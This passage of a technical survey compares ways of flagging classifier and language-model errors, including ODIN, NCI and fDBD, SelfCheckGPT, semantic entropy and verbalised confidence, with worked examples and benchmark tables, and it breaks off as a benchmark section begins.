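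ODIN can still be useful for predicting errors. Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that their CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 80% of familiar images. The classifier labelled about 98.5% of the accepted images correctly, but only around 82% of the rejected ones, so the rejected fifth contained roughly three-quarters of its errors. They did not run the same analysis for MSP, so the result doesn't show whether rescaling helped or hurt.

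Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, compared how well detectors predict wrong answers directly. One version of their method sums the squares of all the class probabilities, at a temperature of 1 in its simplest form. The sum is 0.61 for the first set of logits above and 0.96 for the second, so it ranks them in the same order as MSP. They report that DOCTOR beat ODIN and MSP on images and on sentiment analysis. When the methods could also alter the input, DOCTOR reduced the rate of wrongly rejected answers by up to 4%.

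Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, distinguish three quantities: how likely the model is to be wrong, how unfamiliar the input is, and how much a detector's verdict depends on the particular reference data used to build it. They found that ranking the scores by how well they detected misclassification gave almost the opposite order to ranking them by how reproducible their verdicts were.

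### What the push adds

For a small ε, the effect of the altered pixels follows from a first-order approximation. The change in the log-probability is the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's change multiplied by its gradient. ODIN gives each change the same sign as the gradient, so every product is positive:

log S_ŷ(x̃; T) ≈ log S_ŷ(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x; T)‖₁

The last term is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. If an image had only three pixels, with gradients of 0.5, −2 and 1, ODIN would raise the first and third pixels by ε and lower the second by ε. The log-probability would rise by about 3.5ε.

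At a high temperature, the score depends only on the average gap U₁, so ODIN with both modifications ranks images approximately by U₁ + ε‖∇ₓU₁‖₁. The second term is larger when the gap changes more steeply with the pixels.

The bonus helps only if familiar images have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones, meaning their scores are more sensitive to small changes in the input. Liang and colleagues found that this was usually true on the networks and datasets they tested, even when they compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same score, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it for others. Too large an ε also makes detection worse, probably because the first-order approximation no longer holds.

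### Results on small images

The original experiments used classifiers trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from other collections, cropped or shrunk to the same size. The table gives each detector's false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, so lower is better. All the results are for one type of network, DenseNet.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | MSP (%) | ODIN (%) |
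|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.8 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1 | 47.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 88.3 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1 | 81.1 |

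ODIN became known for cutting the rate from 34.7% to 4.3%, the best result on this task in 2017. But the gains depended on the network. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the rate for cropped TinyImageNet images fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

ODIN did worst when the unfamiliar images most resembled the training data. For the last row, Liang and colleagues trained the network on 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested it on the remaining 20. The false positive rate barely moved, and AUROC rose only from 76.6 to 77.8. The best settings they found were a temperature of 1 and an ε of 0.0002, the smallest non-zero value they tried, so the tuned detector was almost plain MSP. In their example, a red pepper from the new classes and an apple from the old ones produced much the same pattern of logits, and rescaling can't separate images whose logits are that similar.

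This row is also the closest to detecting errors, because all the images came from one collection and the network had no correct label for any image from the 20 new classes.

### Choosing the settings

To choose T and ε, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection and picked the values that gave the fewest false positives on them. They then tested ODIN on the rest of that collection. An operator could rarely do this, because it requires having examples in advance of the unfamiliar inputs that the detector is meant to catch.

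They replied that the choice of tuning images hardly matters. Using networks trained on CIFAR-10, they tuned ODIN on one collection and tested it on the others. With DenseNet, settings tuned on random noise still gave a false positive rate of 4.3% on cropped TinyImageNet images. Tuning on cropped LSUN scenes was the exception. It raised the rate on shrunk TinyImageNet images from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below the 40.7% for MSP. The best ε for LSUN crops was zero, so 14.9% is roughly what temperature scaling achieves alone.

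The reply is more limited than it appears, because nearly all these collections favoured the same temperature, 1000. The exchange of settings didn't include the 20 held-out classes, whose best temperature was 1. For DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best temperature for noise images was also 1, so the push to the pixels must have produced the entire fall from 88.3% to 0.5%.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, tuned ODIN without unfamiliar images. They fixed the temperature at 1000 and chose the ε that most increased the average score of familiar validation images. Their comparison of this version with MSP better shows what to expect when the inputs aren't known in advance. The figures are AUROCs in percent.

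| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN without such tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 79.0 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 48.0 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 92.1 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| Photographs of 173 object classes | Sketches of the same classes | 75.5 | 80.7 |
| Photographs of 173 object classes | Quick drawings of the same classes | 78.8 | 96.4 |
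| Photographs of 173 object classes | Photographs of new classes | 75.1 | 69.9 |

ODIN still clearly outperformed MSP on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than MSP on all five collections of objects and scenes from the original study, though it still did better on noise and on photographs of house numbers. The loss on CIFAR-10 is especially important because ODIN's best-known result was on that dataset.

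The last three rows separate covariate shift, where only the style of the picture is new, from semantic shift, where the objects are new and every label the model gives is therefore wrong. ODIN did better than MSP under covariate shift but worse under semantic shift, which is the opposite of what an operator who wants to catch errors would prefer.

Hsu and colleagues also proposed a new classifier design, based on an explanation of why softmax is overconfident. A classifier computes its probabilities as if every input belonged to one of its classes. Suppose an odd image has a 0.1 chance of belonging to any known class and a 0.09 chance of being a dog. If we assume it belongs to a known class, the probability of "dog" becomes 0.09/0.1, or 0.9. Their network therefore computes each logit as a ratio hᵢ(x)/g(x), in the hope that g will learn to behave like the probability of belonging to a known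 class. In effect, g is a temperature that the network sets for each input. Using the largest hᵢ as the score raised AUROC on cropped TinyImageNet images to 97.6 for CIFAR-100. But this method requires training a new classifier, and its AUROC on photographs of new classes was only 69.8, no better than ODIN's.

*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) tested ODIN on larger images and found that it worked best with little or no rescaling. The study ran two ImageNet classifiers on two sources of shifted images, trying temperatures of 1, 10 and 100 and three values of ε. In three of the four cases, the best settings were a temperature of 1 and an ε of zero, which is MSP. In the fourth, the best temperature was 10, again with an ε of zero. The study didn't try a temperature of 1000, but Liang and colleagues had found little benefit beyond 100. ODIN's standard settings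 therefore can't be assumed to suit a new model, even for images.

### What ODIN would need in a language model

Temperature scaling applies to a language model's next-token distribution without any change to the formula. The rest of the method runs into four difficulties.

The first is that text is discrete. Making a pixel slightly brighter produces another valid image, but a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. The nearest equivalent is to perturb the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the bottom of the network. The altered embedding usually matches no token, so no text could produce that input. The developer would also have to choose an ε to suit each model's embeddings and decide whether to perturb the prompt alone or the generated tokens as well.

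A large vocabulary is a more serious problem for the temperature. The runner-up has a weight of one-ninth in U₁ with 10 classes, but less than one part in 100,000 in a model with 128,000 tokens. If the runner-up's logit in the larger model rises from 10 below the top logit to level with it, MSP can fall from almost 1 to 0.5, but U₁ falls by less than 0.0001. At a temperature of 1000, the score would mainly compare the chosen token with implausible continuations.

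ODIN also relies on a sample of familiar inputs to set its threshold, and Hsu and colleagues' version uses one to choose ε. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, point out that language models' training data are often secret, and too large to process even when public. The data are also so varied that a small sample could easily be unrepresentative.

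Finally, each generated token has its own maximum probability and its own gradient. Applying ODIN to each token of a 200-token answer would take 200 backward passes, and the developer would then have to combine 200 scores into one. The combined score could again obscure the model's uncertainty about a single name among many routine words.

Direct tests of ODIN on text are rare. Liang and colleagues left language to future work. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) cites ODIN but doesn't include it among the eight detectors tested. Granese and colleagues did include sentiment analysis, but their classifier chose only between "positive" and "negative", so the test can't show what temperature does. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same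 number leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. None of these studies shows how well the full method would detect false statements in generated text.

### Two other detectors adapted to tokens

Liu and colleagues, mostly at the chip company Qualcomm, adapted two detectors of unfamiliar images, NCI and fDBD, to score each token that a language model generates. They compared a hallucination to the label a classifier has to choose for an object from a class it never learned. Neither detector needs gradients or altered inputs, but both require white-box access because they use the final hidden state.

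Both scores use the geometry of the model's last step. Let z be the final hidden state and w_v the row of the output matrix for token v, so that the token's logit is w_v · z, plus a constant in some models. NCI measures how closely the hidden state points towards the vector of the most probable token, ĉ:

NCI = w_ĉ · (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

In an image classifier, μ is the average hidden state over the training data. That average is unavailable for a language model, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary, which they can calculate from the model's weights alone. In Llama-3.2-3B, whose logits have no added constants, this point is zero, so NCI is the largest logit divided by the length of the hidden state.

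fDBD measures how far the hidden state would have to move before another token overtook the most probable one. For a rival token c, this distance is

D(c) = (logit of ĉ − logit of c) / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

If the logits differ by 1 and the two vectors are 0.5 apart, the distance is 2. fDBD averages the distances to the k other tokens with the highest logits and divides the result by ‖z − μ‖. When k covers the whole vocabulary, fDBD is closely related to ODIN's U₁. Both average the gaps between the top logit and all the others, but fDBD first divides each gap by the distance between the two tokens' vectors.

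For either detector, the score of a whole answer is the average over its tokens. A low score suggests an error.

The first experiments used CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, with Llama-3.2-3B. The model wrote brief reasoning and then a letter, and the researchers graded only the letter. Perplexity had an AUROC of 63.2, and NCI had 66.1. When the researchers estimated μ from CSQA's training questions instead of from the weights, NCI fell to 62.8, below perplexity.

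Varying k showed how much the irrelevant tokens matter.

| Rivals included (k) | AUROC on CSQA (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6 |
| 10 | 68.8 |
| 100 | 69.2 |
| 1,000 | 69.2 |
| 10,000 | 68.9 |
| 100,000 | 68.3 |
| All | 68.2 |

Using 1,000 rivals gave the best result, so leaving out most of the vocabulary helped, but only by about one point over using all of it. The example with four classes would suggest a much larger gain. The average distance to all tokens ranked answers nearly as well as the distance to the runner-up alone. One possible reason is that when a model has high confidence in its next token, that token tends to score far above all the others, not just the runner-up. The experiment tested fDBD, which includes additional scaling, and not ODIN, but the result still weakens the case against averaging over many tokens.

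Liu and colleagues then compared the detectors on a second model and on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and AQuA. The table gives AUROCs in percent. SelfCheckGPT compared three extra samples for each question, and the last row for each model uses a value of k chosen on separate training questions.

| Model | Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity | 63.2 | 69.6 | 72.9 |
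| | MSP | 66.0 | 73.9 | 66.0 |
| | SelfCheckGPT | 64.2 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| | NCI | 66.1 | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| | fDBD, all rivals | 68.2 | 75.6 | 75.8 |
| | fDBD, chosen k | 69.2 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity | 61.9 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| | MSP | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| | SelfCheckGPT | 60.2 | 76.2 | 70.9 |
| | NCI | 71.6 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| | fDBD, all rivals | 71.5 | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| | fDBD, chosen k | 72.5 | 77.2 | 78.2 |

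fDBD with a chosen k had the highest AUROC in all six comparisons, but the size of its lead depends on the competitor. On CSQA with Llama, it beat perplexity by six points and MSP by only about three, while NCI and MSP were practically tied. AQuA has just 254 questions in this test, so differences of two or three points there could easily be due to chance.

MSP's results with Qwen need a different explanation. Its AUROC was also exactly 50.00 on CSQA for three models in the newer Qwen3 family. Ranking answers at random would rarely produce exactly 50.00 this many times. More likely, MSP gave almost every answer the same value, so nearly all pairs of correct and incorrect answers were tied. If so, the result reflects how the researchers computed or rounded the score for those models and is weak evidence against token probabilities in general.

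The advantage of fDBD held in several further tests:

- **Random sampling.** Both detectors assume that the model chooses its most probable token, which isn't always true when it samples. At sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, fDBD still averaged between 68.2 and 69.3 on CSQA, compared with 62.1 to 63.5 for perplexity.
- **A larger model.** With Qwen-3-32B, fDBD reached 65.7 on CSQA and 80.6 on GSM8K, against 58.4 and 76.9 for perplexity. NCI fell slightly below perplexity on GSM8K, at 75.8. The researchers did not run MSP or SelfCheckGPT on this model.
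- **Open-ended questions.** On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, NCI reached 68.2, fDBD 67.8 and perplexity 63.8. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

The extra computation was negligible. Generating a token took 31.9 milliseconds without a detector, 32.5 with NCI and 32.7 with fDBD.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are often a few tokens long. Most of their successes involved written reasoning, which gives the detectors dozens of tokens to average over. They also scored every detector on whether answers were wrong, not on whether questions were unfamiliar. Their results support borrowing formulas from research on unfamiliar images, but they don't show that hallucinations are responses to unfamiliar inputs.

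## SelfCheckGPT and agreement between samples

When ChatGPT launched, its interface returned text without token probabilities, so outside users couldn't compute MSP or perplexity for its answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) proposes a detector that needs only text. It sends the model the same prompt several more times and checks whether the new responses support each sentence of the original response.

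SelfCheckGPT assumes that a model's sampled answers will mostly agree on facts it learned in training and differ on details it made up. Lionel Messi appears so often in training text that nearly every sampled biography will call him a footballer. For an obscure John Smith, many professions are about equally probable, so one sample may call him a carpenter and the next a teacher. Repeated sampling therefore estimates how widely the model spreads its probability over different claims, even when the interface doesn't show the probabilities.

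### Five ways to measure support

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples. In each, a higher score means the sentence is more suspect, and a passage's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

The **BERTScore** variant uses a small language model to score how similar the sentence is to each sentence in a sample, and keeps the highest score. It averages these scores over all the samples and subtracts the average from one. High similarity is only weak evidence that a sample supports the sentence, since two sentences that differ only in a birth year can score almost as high as identical ones.

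SelfCheckGPT's question-answering version uses one system to write multiple-choice questions about a sentence and another to answer them, first from the original response and then from each sample. The simplest score is the share of samples that lead to a different answer. Manakul and colleagues instead assumed that answers match 80% of the time for a true sentence and differ 80% of the time for a false one. With m matches and n mismatches, Bayes' theorem then gives a score of 4ⁿ / (4ᵐ + 4ⁿ). Two matches and three mismatches give 0.8, compared with 0.6 from simple counting. The full version also gives less weight to samples that don't contain the information needed to answer.

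**N-gram.** The detector counts how often each token occurs across the samples and the original response, and converts the counts to probabilities. A sentence's score is the negative log-probability of its rarest token. If the response says that someone studied in Vienna and none of the 20 samples mentions the city, "Vienna" has a count of one and the sentence gets a high score. Counting single tokens worked slightly better than counting longer sequences. A synonym that appears in no sample gets as low a probability as an invented fact, so a later detector, *SelfCheck-Eval*, adds the probabilities of words with very similar embeddings.

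**Natural language inference.** An inference model takes two texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Here the first text is a sample Sⁿ and the second is the sentence rᵢ. With z_e and z_c as the model's logits for "entailment" and "contradiction", the score is

P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

S_NLI(i) = (1/N) Σₙ P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ)

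where N is the number of samples. The formula leaves out the third logit, for "neutral".

**Prompting.** A language model reads one sample and answers whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1, and any other reply as 0.5. Writing xᵢⁿ for the value from sample n, the score is

S_Prompt(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xᵢⁿ

If five samples produce the replies Yes, Yes, No, N/A and Yes, the score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.3.

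The inference and prompting variants differ in how they treat a sample that doesn't mention the claim. The inference model should classify such a sample as neutral, and if its entailment and contradiction logits are about equal, the sample contributes 0.5. In the prompting variant, the correct reply is "No", so an omission counts as much as a contradiction. A true but minor detail that most samples leave out, such as a local award, can then look as suspect as an invented one.

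### The 2023 experiment

To test the variants, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, nearly all of them people. Annotators judged 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences to be entirely invented, 33.1% to contain some false information and 27.0% to be accurate, so 73% were non-factual. The researchers generated each passage at temperature 0 and compared it with 20 samples drawn at temperature 1.

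The table gives AUPRs in percent. The harder task was to find the entirely invented sentences in the 206 passages that weren't completely fabricated. The last column gives the correlation between the detector's passage scores and the human scores, multiplied by 100.

| Score | Non-factual sentences | Harder task | Factual sentences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 | – |
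| Average negative log-probability | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 | 57.0 |
| Maximum negative log-probability | 87.51 | 35.88 | 50.46 | 57.8 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 | 58.2 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 | 61.1 |
| N-gram (rarest token) | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 | 64.7 |
| Inference | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 | 74.1 |
| Prompting | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 78.3 |

In SelfCheckGPT, the method of comparing samples mattered at least as much as the sampling itself. The prompting version did best on every measure, and the natural language inference version was close behind on most. The BERTScore, question answering and n-gram versions were worse at finding non-factual sentences than scoring each sentence by its least probable token, which needs no extra samples.

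The score of 93.42 is also less impressive than it looks, because guessing scores 72.96. Prompting closed about three-quarters of the gap between guessing and a perfect score on the full set, but only a third of it on the harder task. Some of that task's difficulty comes from its labels, which count partly false sentences as negatives.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the first paragraph of each subject's Wikipedia article. The prompting method's score barely changed on non-factual sentences, at 93.59, but rose from 53.19 to 65.26 on the harder task of finding invented sentences in partly sound passages. Agreement between samples was therefore about as good as the encyclopedia for flagging non-factual sentences in this collection, where most sentences were wrong, but clearly worse on the harder task.

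When ChatGPT judged whether each sample supported a sentence, four samples gave a correlation of 76.5, nearly as high as the 78.3 from twenty. When GPT-3 judged its own text with four samples, the correlation was 73.1. The two models gave opposite answers on 18% of the sentence-sample pairs, and weaker models couldn't do the task at all.

The experiment covered one model and one kind of text, and its comparison with entropy was incomplete. GPT-3's interface supplied the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, so the researchers had to compute entropy from those. Average entropy did worse than average log-probability on GPT-3, but it did better (80.80 against 75.43) when they scored the same passages with the full probabilities of another model, LLaMA-30B. Entropy computed from GPT-3's full probabilities might therefore have compared better with SelfCheckGPT.

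### Grouping answers by meaning

SelfCheckGPT scores a given sentence, whereas *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) measures how much a model's answers to a question differ in meaning. Its score, semantic entropy, corrects a flaw in ordinary entropy, which counts two phrasings of the same answer as a disagreement.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question and record the probability of each.
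2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. An inference model makes both checks. The question matters because "Paris" alone isn't a statement, but it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when someone has asked for the capital.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over the groups:

   SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x), where p(c | x) = Σ_{s ∈ c} p(s | x)

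   Here x is the question, c is a group and s is an answer in it.

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "Lyon" 0.2. The entropy over the three strings is 1.03 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Semantic entropy counts the first two as one answer with a probability of 0.8, because they mean the same thing, and is 0.50 nats. The difference of 0.53 nats comes entirely from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

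Semantic entropy describes the whole distribution, so it's the same whichever answer the user receives. If the model replies "Lyon", the score is still 0.50. SelfCheckGPT would score the two replies differently, since most samples would support "Paris" and few would support "Lyon".

Kuhn and colleagues hand-checked 300 grouping decisions and found that the inference model was right on 92.7% of those from TriviaQA and 95.5% of those from CoQA, a set of conversational questions. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues added a black-box version for models whose probabilities are unavailable. It uses the share of samples in each group, so eight answers of "Paris" out of ten count as 0.8. They found that it performed about as well as the original.

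The main semantic entropy experiment tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five question sets, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 79.0%, against 69.1% for entropy without the grouping. This is strong evidence that grouping by meaning helps, at least for those models and for answers about a sentence long.

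Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect only one kind of hallucination, confabulations, which they defined as answers that are wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They excluded errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data. Their AUROC counted every wrong answer, including the consistent ones, so they regard it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

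Omission became a problem again in longer texts, because regenerated sentences could differ in topic without disagreeing about any fact. When Farquhar and colleagues regenerated a sentence of a biography, one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. They therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then compared the claim with three new answers to each of its questions. This ensures that every sample addresses the claim being checked, which SelfCheckGPT's samples may not.

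The grouping rule also caused errors. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Because the exact date implies the year but not the reverse, the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly reported a confabulation. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness, giving the example that "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century". It replaces the separate groups with a graph of logical relations between answers.

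Other work has mainly tried to reduce the computation that semantic entropy requires. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate that takes much less computation. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) drops the inference model and groups answers by the distance between their embeddings. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids sampling by training a simple classifier to estimate semantic entropy from hidden states. These methods change how researchers estimate the disagreement between answers, but they don't make disagreement a better sign of error.

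### When agreement is a sign of truth

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most uncertainty methods for language models are just clustering algorithms, which measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not whether they are correct. The methods do calculate only consistency, but consistency can still be evidence of correctness, and Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) worked out when it is in *The Illusion of Certainty*.

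When a question has only one right answer, high semantic entropy guarantees that the model gives no answer, including the right one, a large share of the probability.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because the dominant answer may be wrong. Tomov and colleagues bound how often this can happen, using the model's average loss, the mean of −log(probability of the right answer). Suppose the average loss is 0.3 and, on half of all questions, entropy is low enough for one answer to have at least 95% of the probability. If that answer is wrong, the right one has at most 5%, so the loss is at least −log 0.05, or about 3.0. This can happen on at most 0.3/3.0, or 10%, of all questions, which is a fifth of the low-entropy ones. The dominant answer must therefore be right on at least 80% of the low-entropy questions.

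The bound applies to an average over a particular set of questions. If the average loss rises to 1.5, the model could be confidently wrong on every low-entropy question, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Popular misconceptions are the clearest example of errors that these methods miss. Suppose the training text often repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and all ten samples repeat it too. Semantic entropy and the SelfCheckGPT prompt score are then both zero, because every sample supports the claim. Farquhar acknowledged this limit in a University of Oxford press release (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

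### Questions with several right answers

Samples can also disagree when every answer is correct. In one example from Tomov and colleagues, the task is to name an essential component of the fire triangle, which may be heat, fuel or oxygen. They estimated the proper distribution from how often each answer appears with the topic in text, and got 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that matched this distribution perfectly would never be wrong, but its semantic entropy would be 1.1 nats, almost the maximum for three answers. SelfCheckGPT would do no better, because if 20 samples split seven, seven and six, with seven saying "heat", the other 13 would not support that answer and it would get a prompt score of 0.65.

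A model that divides its probability equally between three answers has the same entropy whether all three are right or only one is, but in the second case it is wrong two-thirds of the time. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed from the answer distribution alone can always tell such cases apart. On their datasets of questions with several answers, the performance of existing methods fell to near chance. The proof does not rule out detectors that also use the question, whose wording ("Name one...") often shows that several answers are acceptable.

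Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured the effect using three versions of each of 539 questions. One version had a single right answer, another accepted any of several, and the third lacked the information needed to answer it, so the only correct response was to ask for clarification. They tested five models and measured how much the average quality of the answers improved as they discarded the most suspect ones. A score of 0 means the order of discarding was no better than random, and 1 means it was ideal. Verbalised confidence, in the last row, is a confidence figure that the model outputs when prompted for one.

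| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Number of meanings among the samples | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

When several answers were right, semantic entropy's performance fell about as much as that of plain sequence probability. Grouping answers by meaning removes differences in wording, but "heat" and "fuel" differ in meaning, so they count as different answers even when both are right. The scores still did better than discarding answers at random, so they deteriorated less than in Tomov and colleagues' tests.

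When questions were ambiguous, by contrast, the models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation and often answered consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes the same risk in programming, where a model given an incomplete specification may produce the same wrong solution in every sample. With GPT-4.1-mini, drawing more samples made this less common.

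Samples can disagree because the input is ambiguous, the model lacks knowledge or decoding is random. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) computes semantic entropy separately for each cause by varying one while holding the others fixed. The separation isn't complete, because an ambiguous prompt can also make random decoding more variable. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a signal of ambiguity helps to predict errors from semantic uncertainty. Its models need training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or not, and such labels may not exist for a new task.

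### Proofs and other long reasoning

A theorem can have many valid proofs. One proof that √2 is irrational assumes that it equals a fraction in lowest terms and shows that the numerator and denominator must both be even. Another counts the prime factors on each side of an equation. If a model's answer gives the first proof and the samples give the second, the samples don't support the answer's individual steps, so sentence-by-sentence checking would flag correct steps.

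Liu and colleagues say that sampling methods have difficulty with reasoning partly because a problem can have many valid reasoning paths. They add that drawing several samples takes a lot of compute, especially when each one contains many steps.

One remedy is to compare only the samples' final answers. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) samples several lines of reasoning, groups them by final answer and computes the entropy over the groups. It uses low entropy to choose which of the model's own solutions to train on. The approach works when the answer is a number or a short phrase. It can't check a proof, because every attempt ends with the statement it was meant to prove, so all the samples would agree whether or not their arguments were valid.

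Comparing final answers also misses errors in the intermediate steps. Two solutions may both end in 42 even though one contains two mistakes that cancel out.

### Asking the model about its own answer

A user can also ask the model to state how confident it is, for example as "80%" or "fairly certain". This rating is called verbalised confidence, and obtaining it requires only text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats it as the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct.

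In self-evaluation, the user shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is true. The confidence score is the probability the model gives to the token "True", or to the matching option letter, so this version needs access to token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues tested a form called P(True), in which the prompt also listed the other sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts. Its average AUROC was 69.8%, compared with 79.0% for semantic entropy, although it seemed to improve with model size.

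Neither method directly measures agreement between samples. Self-evaluation measures how likely the model is to continue a prompt by endorsing the answer. A popular myth in the training text may make both the myth and its endorsement likely. P(True) can also draw on agreement, because the prompt includes the alternative answers.

Verbalised confidence is harder to interpret because the model generates the rating as text. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether the rating estimates correctness. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

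Ratings on a labelled scale distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 53% to 65%, compared with 62% to 80% for the probability of the chosen option. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the ratings' AUROC was 5 to 26 points higher for predicting which answers the model would later withhold than for predicting which were correct. The probability of the chosen option showed no such consistent gap.

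The gap could arise simply because a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. The rating would then predict the decision well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it separated right from wrong answers only about as well as chance. Kumaran concludes that verbalised confidence mostly reflects a model's readiness to commit to its answer. It is safer to conclude that, on these questions, verbalised confidence added very little information about correctness beyond the token probability.

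Verbalised confidence can be well calibrated and still be poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it was off by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points. Recalibration cut the error to about 3 points or less, but AUROC was still only 53% to 60%. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found calibration errors of about 4 points for both verbalised confidence and agreement between samples. Agreement had more than twice the resolution, which measures how much actual accuracy differs between answers with high and low confidence. The two scores covered partly different questions, so the comparison isn't exact.

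Verbalised confidence sometimes does as well as measures of agreement between samples. On Goloburda and colleagues' questions with one right answer, it averaged 0.611, slightly above the 0.589 for semantic entropy. Its scores varied widely between models, from 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.855 for GPT-4.1. On questions with several right answers, it remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but fell sharply for Llama-3.3-70B. Ratings can also be useless because they hardly vary. In one test in Kumaran's experiment, Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 on more than 98% of the questions, so its ratings could barely be used to rank its answers.

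## Results on hallucination benchmarks

Results from different papers are hard to compare because researchers usually test a new detector on a few datasets, with their own prompts, number of samples and rules for marking answers. OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, runs 16 detectors on the same responses to 17 datasets. The responses come from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B), and for seven of the datasets also from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-70B.

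### The tasks

| Dataset | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Answer multiple-choice science questions |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions in its own words |
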